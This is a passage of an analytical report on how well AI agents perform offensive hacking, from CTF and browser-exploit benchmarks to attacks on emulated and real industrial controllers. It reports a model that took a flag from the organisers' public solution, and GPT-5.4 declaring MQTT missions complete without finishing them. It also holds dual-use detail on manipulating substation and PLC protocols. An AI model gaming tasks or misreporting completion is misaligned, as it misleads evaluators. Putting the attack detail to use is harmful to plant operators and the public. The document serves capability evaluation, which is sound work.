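The task exposed the flag directly in 151 of the unsupported cases, and the agent recalled the flag or looked it up in only 17. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the website it was supposed to attack, so it took the flag from the organisers' written solution in their public code repository.

Agents still score lower on fresh tasks. According to Milner and colleagues, *CTFusion* (2026) found that agents solved 14.4% of an established collection, NYU CTF Bench, but only 6.3% of tasks in live competitions. Giving one agent web search raised its score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of its flags came from public solutions. The live tasks may also have been harder, so memory and search may not explain the whole difference.

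*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models remember binary tasks. The researchers gave nine Claude and GPT-5 models the descriptions of reverse-engineering tasks without the programs. The models produced some of the flags from picoCTF, a student contest, but showed very little recall of tasks from NYU CTF Bench. When the researchers renamed or reworded tasks that agents had solved with access to the programs, most of the solutions still worked.

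Benkraouda and colleagues also examined where the agents failed. On hard tasks, agents usually managed to take the program apart and recover its structure but couldn't work out what it did. Few of these attempts succeeded with more time or reasoning effort. Missing tools cannot explain the failures, because the agents had disassemblers, decompilers and debuggers. An agent with a working PLC client could get stuck in the same way, reading every register without understanding the industrial process.

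Milner and colleagues report that models' security knowledge did not translate into skill at attack or defence on CAIBench, a 2025 collection of more than 10,000 security tasks and questions. Practice may therefore help an agent more than training text alone.

### Web and binary scores compared

Whether web tasks are easier than binary ones depends on the type of binary task. CTF organisers separate reverse engineering from "pwn", in which the attacker must exploit a flaw in a running program to take control of it.

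*CTFusion* tested GPT-4.1 and other older models on NYU CTF Bench and reported the scores by category. On average, the agents solved 18.4% of the reverse-engineering problems, 17.8% of the web problems and 10.8% of the pwn problems in up to three attempts. The first two figures are practically equal. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 15 web problems, so a single problem could change an agent's web score by nearly seven points. GPT-4.1 solved 20% of the web problems with one scaffold and 27% with another, a difference of one problem.

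*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), which reviews results from several such collections, describes a similar pattern. Models were weaker on pwn and on programs with deliberately obscured code. Scaffolds raised scores in every category, but most of all in web, probably because a web server's replies give an agent so much feedback.

The leading models have since scored well above these results. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known critical flaws in web applications, and early agents completed at most 13% of its tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the company had stopped using CVE-Bench and its own CTFs because they were saturated, meaning the best models scored too highly to be distinguished from one another.

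Some binary tests have reached that point or are close to it, but scores often depend on how much the agent has to do. CyberGym contains 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects, and an agent succeeds if it makes the program crash. ExploitGym also requires the agent to run its own code on the target. In June 2026, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported two OpenAI models' scores on both tests. GPT-5.5 reached 82% on CyberGym and 26% on ExploitGym, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version specialised for security work, reached 86% and 40%. The two tests use different sets of flaws, but much of the gap probably comes from the extra work needed to turn a crash into code execution.

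Lee and Brumley (2026) argue in *ExploitBench* that web and binary tasks differ in the work needed to build an exploit. They describe exploiting a web flaw as essentially a single step, after which the attacker either has the data or does not. Taking over a hardened program, they argue, requires building several partial forms of control, each of which depends on the last. Web exploits can involve more than one step, but the distinction is consistent with the scores.

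AI models therefore still seem to do better on web tasks than at exploiting well-defended programs, although one model has since achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which uses known browser flaws. They do little or no better on web tasks than at reverse engineering or triggering crashes. This comparison is rough because none of these tests matches web and binary tasks by how long they take a person, and the programs in ExploitGym include the Linux kernel, which is a much harder target than a typical web application.

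### Old and new flaws in a browser engine

All the flaws in ExploitBench are in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. V8's developers have added many layers of protection. The benchmark allows a comparison, within this one engine, of flaws that may have been in a model's training data with flaws that cannot have been.

Lee and Brumley chose 41 known flaws in V8. For each, the agent receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no working attack. The score depends on how far the agent gets through 16 steps, grouped into five tiers. The agent has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain limited control of memory inside V8's protective sandbox, extend that control beyond the sandbox and finally run code of its choice.

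In May 2026, nearly every model reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw, but most then stopped early. In the standard set-up, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 flaws, gained control inside the sandbox on 13 and achieved code execution on none. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, achieved code execution on 18. In OpenAI's own coding scaffold, GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on one flaw and cost about a fifth as much per attempt. The scaffold therefore mattered much less than the model.

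The public models did best on flaws in which V8 treats one kind of data as another while running WebAssembly, a compact program format for browsers. Lee and Brumley note that the relevant code is compact and the route to an attack is short and documented. Flaws in V8's compiler were harder because the agent had to reason about several stages of optimisation and their timing. This difference largely disappeared for Mythos Preview, whose 18 successes included both types. A gap between familiar and awkward targets can therefore close as models improve.

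Progress over the summer was fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the new model scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI suspected that training on old flaws had helped, so it built a second test, described in its *Path to Astra* (2026), with 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this test.

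Part of the drop may come from how OpenAI scored the tasks. On the public set, a task earns full marks if any of five attempts achieves code execution, and partial marks otherwise. A score of 100% therefore means Astra achieved code execution at least once in each of the 41 tasks. The 39.0% is a rate of code execution with no partial marks. Because 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, which is not a whole number, the figure must be an average, probably over repeated attempts.

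If Astra had a 39% chance on every new flaw, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed on about 92% of them. If it always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others, extra attempts would not raise its success rate. The counting could therefore explain anywhere from none to most of the drop.

The new tasks may also be harder. They cover official Chrome releases as well as V8, while the public set runs V8 outside a full browser. OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may not allow code execution under the test's conditions, so even a perfect attacker might score below 100%.

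Astra's memory of published flaws helped it in at least one public task. It failed to exploit the flaw that the task described, then recalled a different published flaw, built an attack on that one and achieved code execution. OpenAI accepts that such recall may have inflated Astra's perfect score.

In May, Lee and Brumley looked for memorised attacks in their own tests. Their grader changes the memory layout between rounds, so an agent that copies fixed addresses from a published attack gets no credit. They found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, and none earned credit. The successful agents seemed to remember general techniques, as a human specialist would, although the researchers do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

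Three more of OpenAI's tests help separate the effect of memorized solutions from that of task difficulty. SRE-Bench measures reverse engineering on 262 binaries built from 19 privately written programs, so no solutions were available to learn from. ExploitGym uses known flaws. Sandbox Bench has 22 targets, such as file readers and program runtimes, and all but one of its flaws were unknown to the software's developers.

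| Test | Could the model have seen the flaw or program in training? | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, public set | Yes | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitGym | Yes | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | No | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Almost never | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | No | 39.0% | 5.5% |

Astra did badly on the known flaws in ExploitGym and well on the private programs in SRE-Bench, the reverse of what would be expected if memory were the main influence. Difficulty must therefore matter a good deal, and the drop on recent V8 flaws is weak evidence that Astra relied on remembered attacks.

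Memorization cannot explain Astra's lead over Sol on the new flaws either. OpenAI notes that ExploitBench's limit of 300 turns held Sol back, and that Sol scored 11.5% with looser limits. Astra's score was still more than three times as high. Astra also did better on Sandbox Bench, where it found and exploited flaws in ten targets, compared with one for Sol.

The recent flaws were new to the models, but they were already familiar with V8 because its source code and many accounts of past attacks on it are public. ExploitBench can therefore show how models handle a flaw they have not seen. A little-known industrial protocol is a harder test of what the training data covers, because the whole subject may be missing.

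### Uneven skill within ordinary computing

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous hacking skills, compared the same two OpenAI models on three sets of tasks in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The results vary widely, even though the tasks largely involve ordinary computers.

| Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated: network attack simulation | 100% | 94% |
| Isolated: vulnerability research and exploitation | 100% | 85% |
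| Isolated: evasion | 52% | 51% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 59% | 27% |
| Real products, all 226 challenges | 38% | 15% |

The weakest results were in evasion, which means getting past security measures without detection. Astra solved 20 of the 22 isolated challenges at least once. Since it never failed in the other two categories, both unsolved challenges must have been in evasion. The new model was also no better at evasion than the old one, although it improved almost everywhere else.

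A model can therefore score 48 points lower on one kind of task than on another even when the test includes no industrial equipment. Poor feedback may be part of the reason, since a defence can detect an intruder without alerting them. The evasion tasks may also be harder for other reasons. The three categories contain only 22 challenges in total, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

The tests on real products are the most realistic of the three. Irregular gave the models current software and hardware and a goal, but did not plant flaws or tell them how to reach the goal. Astra succeeded on 86 challenges and Sol on 34. For example, Astra found a previously unknown memory flaw in a widely used database and used it to run code on the server. On an up-to-date phone, it found a way for an app that could only read text messages to change or delete them.

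Irregular had sorted these challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions matched the results poorly. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any of the seven challenges in the highest difficulty group. If specialists cannot predict how hard these tasks will be for a model, their ratings are an unreliable basis for comparing web tasks with industrial ones.

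Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts did when they gave Astra more resources. With the source code and up to 64 helper agents, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's sandbox in a build that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The experts supervised the work for safety but contributed no ideas. A model's failure within one test's limits may therefore be weak evidence of what it can do with more resources.

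### Chained attacks, defenders and unfamiliar equipment

Isolated tasks don't test the ability to join steps together. A real intrusion may need dozens of steps across several machines, and a mistake in one can spoil the next. According to Irregular's figures, Astra never failed an isolated network attack but completed multi-stage scenarios only 59% of the time. It succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, so the problem was more often unreliability than a complete lack of some skill. AISI and others test longer chains of steps on whole simulated networks.

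CTFs also seldom have anyone defending the target. An agent can send a hundred noisy requests and lose only time, whereas on a defended network the first few might get it blocked. The evasion scores suggest that this difference matters. AISI gives the same warning about its larger simulated networks, which in April 2026 had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Performance on unfamiliar targets is the hardest to judge from these results. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on the share of checkpoints they passed in realistic CTF challenges. The best model averaged 35% in April 2026. Agents did best on common types of challenge and worst where they had to discover something non-standard and adapt over a long attempt. An attack on an undocumented industrial controller would require similar discovery and adaptation, but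 the targets in these challenges were ordinary computers.

Some of the newer tests include hardware, but the evidence they provide is limited. SRE-Bench includes firmware, the software built into a device, but the agent studies a file and does not have to operate the device. The real products Irregular tested include hardware, but it gives one total for hardware and software together. The device it describes is a modern phone, whose operating system has extensive public documentation. An agent's score on phones or browsers is a poor guide to how it would handle a PLC.

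## Tests on industrial files, traffic and emulated devices

Between late 2025 and spring 2026, researchers published several tests on industrial technology. The cheapest to run use configuration files, recordings of network traffic and software copies of industrial devices, which an agent can attack without endangering a plant. Agents did well on much of this material. When they failed, the main obstacle was often something other than an unfamiliar industrial protocol.

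### An electrical substation in software

A substation links power lines and changes the voltage between them. Its protection relays are small computers that measure the current and open a circuit breaker when they detect a fault, such as a short circuit. In a digital substation, the relays exchange measurements and commands as network messages, and engineers describe the installation in configuration files. The IEC 61850 standards define the names in the files and the format of the messages.

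Keppler and colleagues built CritBench, published in April 2026, around such a substation. Thirty of its 81 tasks use configuration files from real hardware. An agent might have to count the overcurrent functions in a relay, find a device that bridges two parts of the network, or compare versions of a file to spot an unauthorised change. Another 30 tasks use recorded traffic. Some require a single fact, such as the name of a data set, while others require the agent to combine recordings, for example by taking a device's identifier from one and finding its network address in another.

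In the remaining 21 tasks, the target is a live program that imitates a substation device and responds to real protocol messages. The agent may have to open a breaker, change the threshold at which the protection reacts, or replace a measurement with a false one. The grading software checks the state of the imitation device, for example whether the breaker's control value has changed, instead of relying on the agent's account. Some tasks give partial credit.

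The team tested five models with and without CritLayer, its set of ready-made protocol functions. Without CritLayer, the agents worked almost entirely by typing commands. Three of the models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, come from OpenAI. The other two, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5, are Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each table cell gives the score without CritLayer, then the score with it.

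| Model | Configuration files | Recorded traffic | Live devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7% → 94.7% | 85.0% → 93.3% | 60.1% → 98.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5% → 96.9% | 90.0% → 86.7% | 25.5% → 82.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4% → 97.4% | 75.0% → 86.7% | 31.2% → 82.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% → 96.1% | 76.7% → 83.3% | 48.3% → 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7% → 79.1% | 23.3% → 33.3% | 39.9% → 57.2% |

Keppler and colleagues also give GPT-5.1 an overall score of 86.4%. This matches neither of its combined scores, which are 82.5% without the tools and 95.1% with them, so the separate figures are the ones to use. The overall score is probably an average over three runs, two without the tools and one with them. This average matches the overall scores of all five models to within about 0.3 points. GPT-5.1's 85.0% on traffic also equals 25.5 of 30 tasks, and averaging two runs would explain the half task.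 If this is right, every score with the tools comes from a single run.

### What the protocol tools changed

There are so few live tasks that each is worth almost five points, so small differences between models mean little. But the tools raised all five models' live scores, four of them by more than 28 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison is also unusually clean because only the tools changed. With the tools, GPT-5.1 did slightly better on live devices than on files.

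Two kinds of mistake explain many of the failures on live devices. One is trying to write to variables that a client can only read. IEC 61850 sorts a device's data by purpose, with the code ST for status, MX for measurements and CO for control. A breaker's position appears under both status and control. The device updates the status value to report whether the breaker is open, and a client writes to the control value to open or close it. Agents often found the right breaker but wrote to its status value, which has no effect.

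The other kind of mistake involved IEC 60870-5-104, the protocol that links substations with control centres. A client has to open the session and request the device's values in a fixed order, and each message from the device includes a number that gives the reason for sending it. For example, 7 confirms a command and 47 means the address in the command does not exist. Agents had trouble interpreting these numbers and matching addresses to functions, which stalled some runs.

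GPT-5.1 lost less than 2% of the available credit, so it must have made few such mistakes with the protocol tools. Weaker models kept making them. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 often repeated the same action when a tool returned unfamiliar binary data or failed without an error message. The median MiniMax run used 57,400 tokens, compared with 17,400 for GPT-5.1.

The better models seemed to know the subject, since they could read configuration files full of the standard's abbreviations and say what the equipment did. They had much more trouble composing a valid command and understanding the reply. CritBench therefore supports missing tools and poor feedback as explanations for these failures more than it supports the models never having learned about substations. It cannot separate the first two explanations, because CritLayer both composes the messages and returns the replies in a structured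 form. A version that sent correct messages but returned the raw replies would help show which matters more.

Training coverage can't be ruled out altogether, for two reasons. First, some of the instructions supplied knowledge that the model would otherwise have needed. For example, one prompt for the traffic tasks explains what ST, MX and CO stand for. Second, the ready-made functions contain knowledge of which messages to send and in what order. An agent with more practice might have written such functions itself, much as GPT-5.4 wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck. The models may have had too little practice with substations even if they had read enough about them.

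GPT-5 nano gained the least from the tools on the live tasks and still failed many of them. The weakest agent in the experiments with obscure programming languages also gained little from working code. A working client seems to remove one obstacle for an agent that can already plan a sequence of steps.

CritBench is less useful for measuring the size of the gap between industrial and ordinary hacking. It has no human completion times, so its tasks can't be matched with web tasks of equal difficulty. CritBench's tasks are probably short compared with those in other hacking tests. GPT-5.1's median run took 25 seconds and cost three cents, whereas AISI's longest isolated tasks take a human expert eight hours or more.

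### Missions against emulated microcontrollers

APIOT, published by ElZemity and colleagues in May 2026, used simpler targets than substation devices. Its agents attacked emulated microcontrollers, small chips that a program on an ordinary computer imitated closely enough to run their software.

In each run, the agent first had to find the vulnerable devices on the network, exploit a flaw and confirm the effect, usually a crash. It then acted as the defender, blocking the attack with a network filter and checking that the filter worked. The agent had functions for sending messages in each protocol, but none that launched a named attack. It had to choose the message contents itself and work out what kind of faulty message the device would mishandle.

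Besides Modbus, the devices used the Constrained Application Protocol (CoAP) and MQTT. CoAP is similar to HTTP, the web's request protocol, but more compact, for devices with little memory. With MQTT, devices publish messages under named topics through a central server, and others subscribe to the topics they need. Both CoAP and MQTT are open standards that are also common outside industry, for example in home devices.

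The main experiment used one model, MiniMax M2.5, on three network layouts. The first was flat, with every device directly reachable. The second had barriers like those of the Purdue model. In the third and most layered, the agent had to pass through two intermediate machines to reach its targets.

| Network layout | Modbus missions completed | CoAP missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
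| Divided as in the Purdue model | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Three layers | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Modbus, the most specifically industrial of the protocols, never caused a failure. In all seven failed CoAP missions, the agent began a suitable attack on the first device within four turns. The missions usually failed after that device had crashed, when the agent had to plan a route to the next one. The model returned three empty responses in a row, and the scaffold ended the run.

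ElZemity and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two protocols use the network. Modbus messages travel over a connection that both sides set up first, so an agent soon learns whether it has reached a device. CoAP messages are sent without one, so a missing reply can mean that the device crashed, the message was lost or the route was wrong. If they are right, the cause is poor feedback, and ordinary software that communicates the same way should be just as difficult. But the empty responses might also be a fault of MiniMax M2.5 itself, since the team did not try other models on the layered network.

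All the missions on the flat network still succeeded when the researchers discarded a fifth of the network traffic and added a 200-millisecond delay, but Modbus missions took an average of 34 turns, up from 23.

### Differences between models

Another 150 of the 290 runs compared five models on the flat network. Each model attempted the CoAP mission ten times with hints about the protocol and ten times without, and an MQTT mission ten times with step-by-step guidance.

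| Model | CoAP with hints | CoAP without hints | MQTT with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Without hints, 44 of the 50 CoAP runs succeeded, so most of the models evidently knew, or could work out, enough about CoAP to attack it. In the failed runs, Claude kept listing possible targets without forming a plan, and MiniMax gave up after four turns without attempting an attack.

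The MQTT mission was harder because it had several stages. The agent had to subscribe, find out which topics the device used, send a shutdown command and confirm that the device had stopped sending messages. Claude and Gemini each got stuck three times while looking for topics. In all ten runs, GPT-5.4 looked around two or three times, declared the mission complete and stopped.

GPT-5.4 never tried MQTT, and its score of zero, the lowest in the study, probably doesn't mean that it couldn't learn the protocol. It had mastered the strange programming languages, and MQTT is well documented, so obscurity can't explain the score. Something about the instructions or the scaffold probably led the model to stop early, and a different scaffold might have produced a very different score.

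### Help from the scaffold and prepared flaws

APIOT relied heavily on its scaffold. A component called the overseer blocked actions that the agent kept repeating, stopped it from attacking devices that had already crashed, and switched it from attack to defence at the right time. It also gave the agent an updated plan every five turns. On the flat network, MiniMax M2.5 completed all 30 missions with the overseer and 27 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The logs contain stronger evidence that the overseer helped. In each of the 30 runs without it, the agent attacked at least once without immediately checking whether the attack had worked.

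The researchers also deliberately made the devices vulnerable, and one of the agent's tools returned a list of targets worth attacking. The agent could therefore assume that every mission had a solution. Someone attacking a commercial device would first have to find out whether it has an exploitable flaw, which can take far longer than exploiting it.

The results of ElZemity and colleagues support the claim that several models from spring 2026 could exploit simple, known kinds of flaw in such devices over industrial protocols when they had suitable tools. This is narrower than their conclusion that attackers' expertise no longer limits the exploitation of these devices. They acknowledge that they have not tested better-protected software or physical chips. They also did not test the models without the protocol tools, so APIOT has no equivalent of CritBench's comparison with and without CritLayer.

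### Devices without a plant

A software copy of a device is easier to attack than a real one, in ways that are hard to measure. CritBench's live targets run on open-source protocol libraries, whose code the models may have seen in training. A commercial relay may use the manufacturer's own version of the protocol, with different quirks and restrictions. APIOT's emulator could run only one microcontroller of the main type at a time, so in networks with several, the others were small Python programs that imitated how the device crashed and recovered.

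The more serious limit is that neither test includes a physical process. In CritBench, a breaker is a value in a program, and the agent completes the task by changing that value. No current is interrupted, no other relay responds and no operator sees an alarm. Zhou and colleagues point out that in a working plant, even a valid command may have no lasting effect. These tests therefore could not have detected whether agents lack process knowledge, and GPT-5.1's 98.1% on live devices is not evidence that it understands what would damage a power grid.

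The samples are also small. At the 95% confidence level, a model that succeeds in all ten attempts could have a true success rate as low as 72%, and one that succeeds in three of ten could have a rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The difference between three and ten successes is too large to be luck, but many of the smaller differences between models could be.

### An industrial hacking contest

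Dragos, an industrial security company, runs a yearly CTF contest whose tasks come from an imaginary attack on an industrial firm. The 2025 contest lasted 48 hours in late October and attracted more than 1,200 teams, according to Dragos' *Another Record-Breaking Year*. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI, an AI agent made by the Spanish company Alias Robotics, solved 32 of the 34 challenges and finished sixth.

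CAI was in first place between the seventh and eighth hours. It solved its last challenge after about 20 hours, and its operators stopped it after 24. The three best human teams each solved 33 challenges, and no team solved the remaining one. Dragos counts 33 challenges in total, presumably because it leaves out the unsolved one.

The authors work for the company that makes CAI, and they chose a flattering measure of its speed. They calculate that CAI scored its first 10,000 points at a rate 37% higher than the top five teams' average. One of those five took more than 20 hours to reach that score, which pulls the average down. The fastest human team reached it only ten minutes after CAI.

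CAI also had human help. Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* describes the agent as working in "fully automated mode", but also reports that people fetched the challenges, submitted the answers and occasionally gave the agent hints. They sometimes used other companies' models alongside CAI's own, alias1, so the result doesn't measure what a single model can do.

The team also took every hint that the organisers offered. Dragos deducted nothing for hints on the easier challenges and one point per hint on the harder ones, in a contest where the winner scored 19,899, so the deductions were a much smaller handicap than Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest. A hint could also gain a team far more than one point. In one 400-point challenge, CAI had to find a flag in a suspicious Windows program. The hints advised players to look at the program without running it and joked that the task was simpler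 than string theory, a reference to "strings", a standard tool that lists the readable text in a file. CAI followed the hint, searched the readable text and found the flag.

### Industrial setting, ordinary skills

That challenge required no knowledge of industrial equipment, and many of the others seem not to require it either. *251030_dragosCTF learning record*, by the player cvestone, reproduces the text of many of them. The two phishing challenges involve files sent to an office worker's computer. The two event log challenges are about how the intruder got a hacking tool onto a Windows machine, and the three binary analysis challenges all use the same Windows program.

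Even the industrial network traffic category has little to do with industry. In four of its five challenges, players had to identify a version of Windows, recover a hidden message from a text file, or repair a damaged recording and read a timestamp. Three puzzles in another category involve messages hidden in coloured shapes, presentation slides and network data. As worded, none of these 14 challenges requires a player to interpret an industrial protocol or understand a PLC program. Another four are trivia questions that players could mostly answer from Dragos's reports.

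The remaining challenges may have been more industrial. One forensic challenge concerns the operator screen of a heating system, but the player has to examine its web browser. The hardware category offered 3,600 of the 20,500 available points, and CAI earned 2,600 of those 3,600. It failed one very hard challenge that only the three best teams solved, and one failure is not enough to show that it is weak with industrial hardware.

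Dragos' *Capture the Flag 2025* advertised "defensive and forensic challenges", in which players mostly study the traces of a past attack, rather than a test of attacks on controllers. CAI's result is good evidence that an agent with some human help can investigate an intrusion at an industrial company, but it does little to show that the agent could operate a PLC. The result should not count as a third industrial benchmark alongside CritBench and APIOT.

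Ordinary hacking skills can still be enough to reach equipment. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe an earlier test in which CAI examined a manufacturer's heat pumps. It found exposed password files, recovered the passwords and could then change heating settings remotely. CAI only had to get past weak IT security, and any physical effects would have come through the product's normal controls.

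Refusals also make scores hard to compare, because a model that refuses an industrial task gets the same zero as one that cannot do it. When the team tried Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused some of the malware and reverse-engineering tasks that CAI solved, even though the instructions explained that the challenges came from a contest. This comparison comes from a competitor, but refusals are a general problem for such tests.

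### Newer models

GPT-5.1, the strongest model in CritBench, dates from November 2025. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra. No results from autumn 2026 models on CritBench or APIOT seem to have been published. Rerunning CritBench with the protocol tools would reveal little, since GPT-5.1 already scored 95.1% overall, but running it without them would be more informative. If a newer model wrote its own client and scored close to 100% on live devices, that would be strong evidence that the missing tools were only a temporary obstacle.

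In a related recent test of planning, Frenos, a security company, gave ten unnamed models information about simulated water and power systems and had them devise attacks. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, compared with 36.2% for the best open-weight model. The gap was smaller in CritBench, where the two open-weight models came within six points of GPT-5.1 overall once they had the protocol tools. A complete plan may be harder for weaker models because it contains many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get ten in a row right about 35% of the time.

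The models did not carry out these plans against real equipment. Frenos found that some plans left out important steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. A plan that seems workable can also fail when a device responds unexpectedly, and CritBench's agents had the most trouble in that situation.

Other evidence suggests the scores from spring 2026 understate what current models can do. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an October test in which leading models achieved all eight attack goals in a laboratory with real controllers.

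## Experiments on real industrial controllers

In the emulated tests, an agent completed a task just by changing a value in a program. PLCBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in August 2026, used four commercial PLCs running simulated processes. An agent succeeded only if it kept the simulated equipment in a harmful state for 30 seconds.

### The set-up

The agents started with access to the PLC's network. Each received the PLC's address, a short description of the process, a goal, and a tool that showed a few readings, such as a tank's level. The agents had no information about which protocol the PLC used, which variables mattered or what the control program did. Each had 100 actions or one hour, whichever ran out first. The rules allowed the agents to read and write values but not to alter the control program, stop the PLC or overwrite a value in a loop.

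The experiments used four processes. In the simplest, the agent had to overfill a tank. The goals in the other three were to overheat a vessel, to make a tank both too full and too hot, and to overfill one of four connected tanks while another stayed at a normal-looking level.

The team paired every PLC with every process, which gave 16 combinations, and checked each one before the tests. First, the process had to stay within safe limits when left alone for an hour. Then a script written with full knowledge of the set-up had to reach the goal, which it did, taking between 50 seconds and just under six minutes. So a broken test or an impossible goal can't explain the agents' failures. But as with CritBench, there are no human completion times.

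Five models attempted each combination three times, for 240 runs. Software scored the runs from recordings of the network traffic and the simulated process, not from the agents' own accounts of what they had achieved.

### Where the runs stopped

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 240 | |
| Found the PLC's control service | 191 | 49 |
| Read valid data | 142 | 49 |
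| Wrote a value that the PLC accepted | 141 | 1 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 | 4 |
| Disturbed the process for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

Of the runs that failed, 98 stopped before the agent had read anything from the PLC, 62 stopped after it had changed a relevant value, and only five stopped in between. An agent that could read from a PLC could nearly always write to it, because the researchers had left the PLCs open to writes. A plant that restricts which computers may write to its PLCs would be harder to attack.

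The early losses came almost entirely from two of the four controllers. Each figure below is out of 60 runs.

| Controller | Protocol | Found the service | Read data | Changed a relevant value | Sustained the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens S7-300 | S7comm | 60 | 60 | 56 | 26 |
| Schneider M241 | Modbus | 59 | 58 | 58 | 32 |
| Beckhoff CX2030 | ADS | 60 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Mitsubishi R08CPU | MC/SLMP | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 |

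Agents got stuck at different points on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi PLCs. Every agent found the Beckhoff service, but most could not get it to return data, and 40 of the 48 runs that got stuck there used all 100 actions. On the Mitsubishi PLC, most agents never found the service, but all 12 that found it also read from it.

GPT-5.5 reached the goal in 38 of its 48 runs, compared with 15 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 9 for Kimi K2.7, 8 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was the only model to succeed at least once in all 16 combinations, although it succeeded in all three runs for only nine of them. Some of the difference between models may come from explicit refusals, which Zhou and colleagues counted as failures.

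GPT-5.5 and Gemini made all 24 successful reads on the two difficult controllers, the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi PLCs. The other three models made 72 attempts on those controllers without reading a single value. In the table, among runs with a relevant write, agents reached the goal more often on the difficult controllers (17 of 23) than on the two easy ones (58 of 114), because the weaker models had already failed on the difficult ones.

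The physical process rarely stopped GPT-5.5. Eight of its ten failures came before it had read any data, three on the Beckhoff PLC and five on the Mitsubishi. It reached the goal in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value. The other four models together did so in 37 of 97 such runs.

### Public material on each protocol

If training coverage explains the early losses, agents should do best with the protocols that appear most often in public text and code. The figures below are only a rough proxy for how much material on each protocol a model's training data contained.

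*A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (Alqahtani and Hammoudeh, 2026) lists the protocols in public industrial datasets and in laboratory systems built for security experiments.

| Protocol | Official specification | Industrial datasets that include it (of 22) | Testbeds that include it (of 24) | PLCBench runs that read data (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | Public | 12 | 19 | 58 |
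| S7comm | Unpublished | 1 | 2 | 60 |
| ADS | Public | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| MC/SLMP | Public | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Having an official specification evidently made little difference to how well agents handled a protocol. Siemens has never published its S7comm protocol, yet agents read data from the Siemens PLC every time. They struggled most with two protocols that have free documentation.

Outsiders have supplied much of what Siemens has not published about its S7comm protocol. *Python wrapper for the snap7 library*, a page on PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python software, offers a free S7comm client and credits the developer of a decoder for Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Researchers have also published many attacks on Siemens controllers. *SoK* (López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 133 papers on PLC security, and its key to the routes used in network-level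 attacks and defences has entries for S7comm, Modbus and Beckhoff but none for Mitsubishi. Working code and published attacks may therefore matter more than an open standard.

The amount of material seems to matter less than whether there is a reasonable supply. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *pymodbus*, a page in a catalogue of open-source packages, listed 1,120 code repositories that relied on the main Python client for Modbus. Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "s7" keyword* listed 50 for the S7comm client. Agents did no better with Modbus, even though its client had more than twenty times as many dependent repositories. Similarly, in the programming-language results, performance collapsed only for the rarest languages.

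ADS doesn't fit this pattern well, because it is not especially rare. The *pyads* package on PyPI provides a Python client with its own documentation, and NuGet, a catalogue of software for Microsoft's .NET platform, showed about 1.6 million downloads of Beckhoff's own ADS package by early 2026. Automated systems account for many such downloads, so the number is a poor measure of how much ADS material a model was trained on. Still, the protocol has a free manual and two free clients, so the models' training data probably included some material about it.

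### Other differences between the controllers

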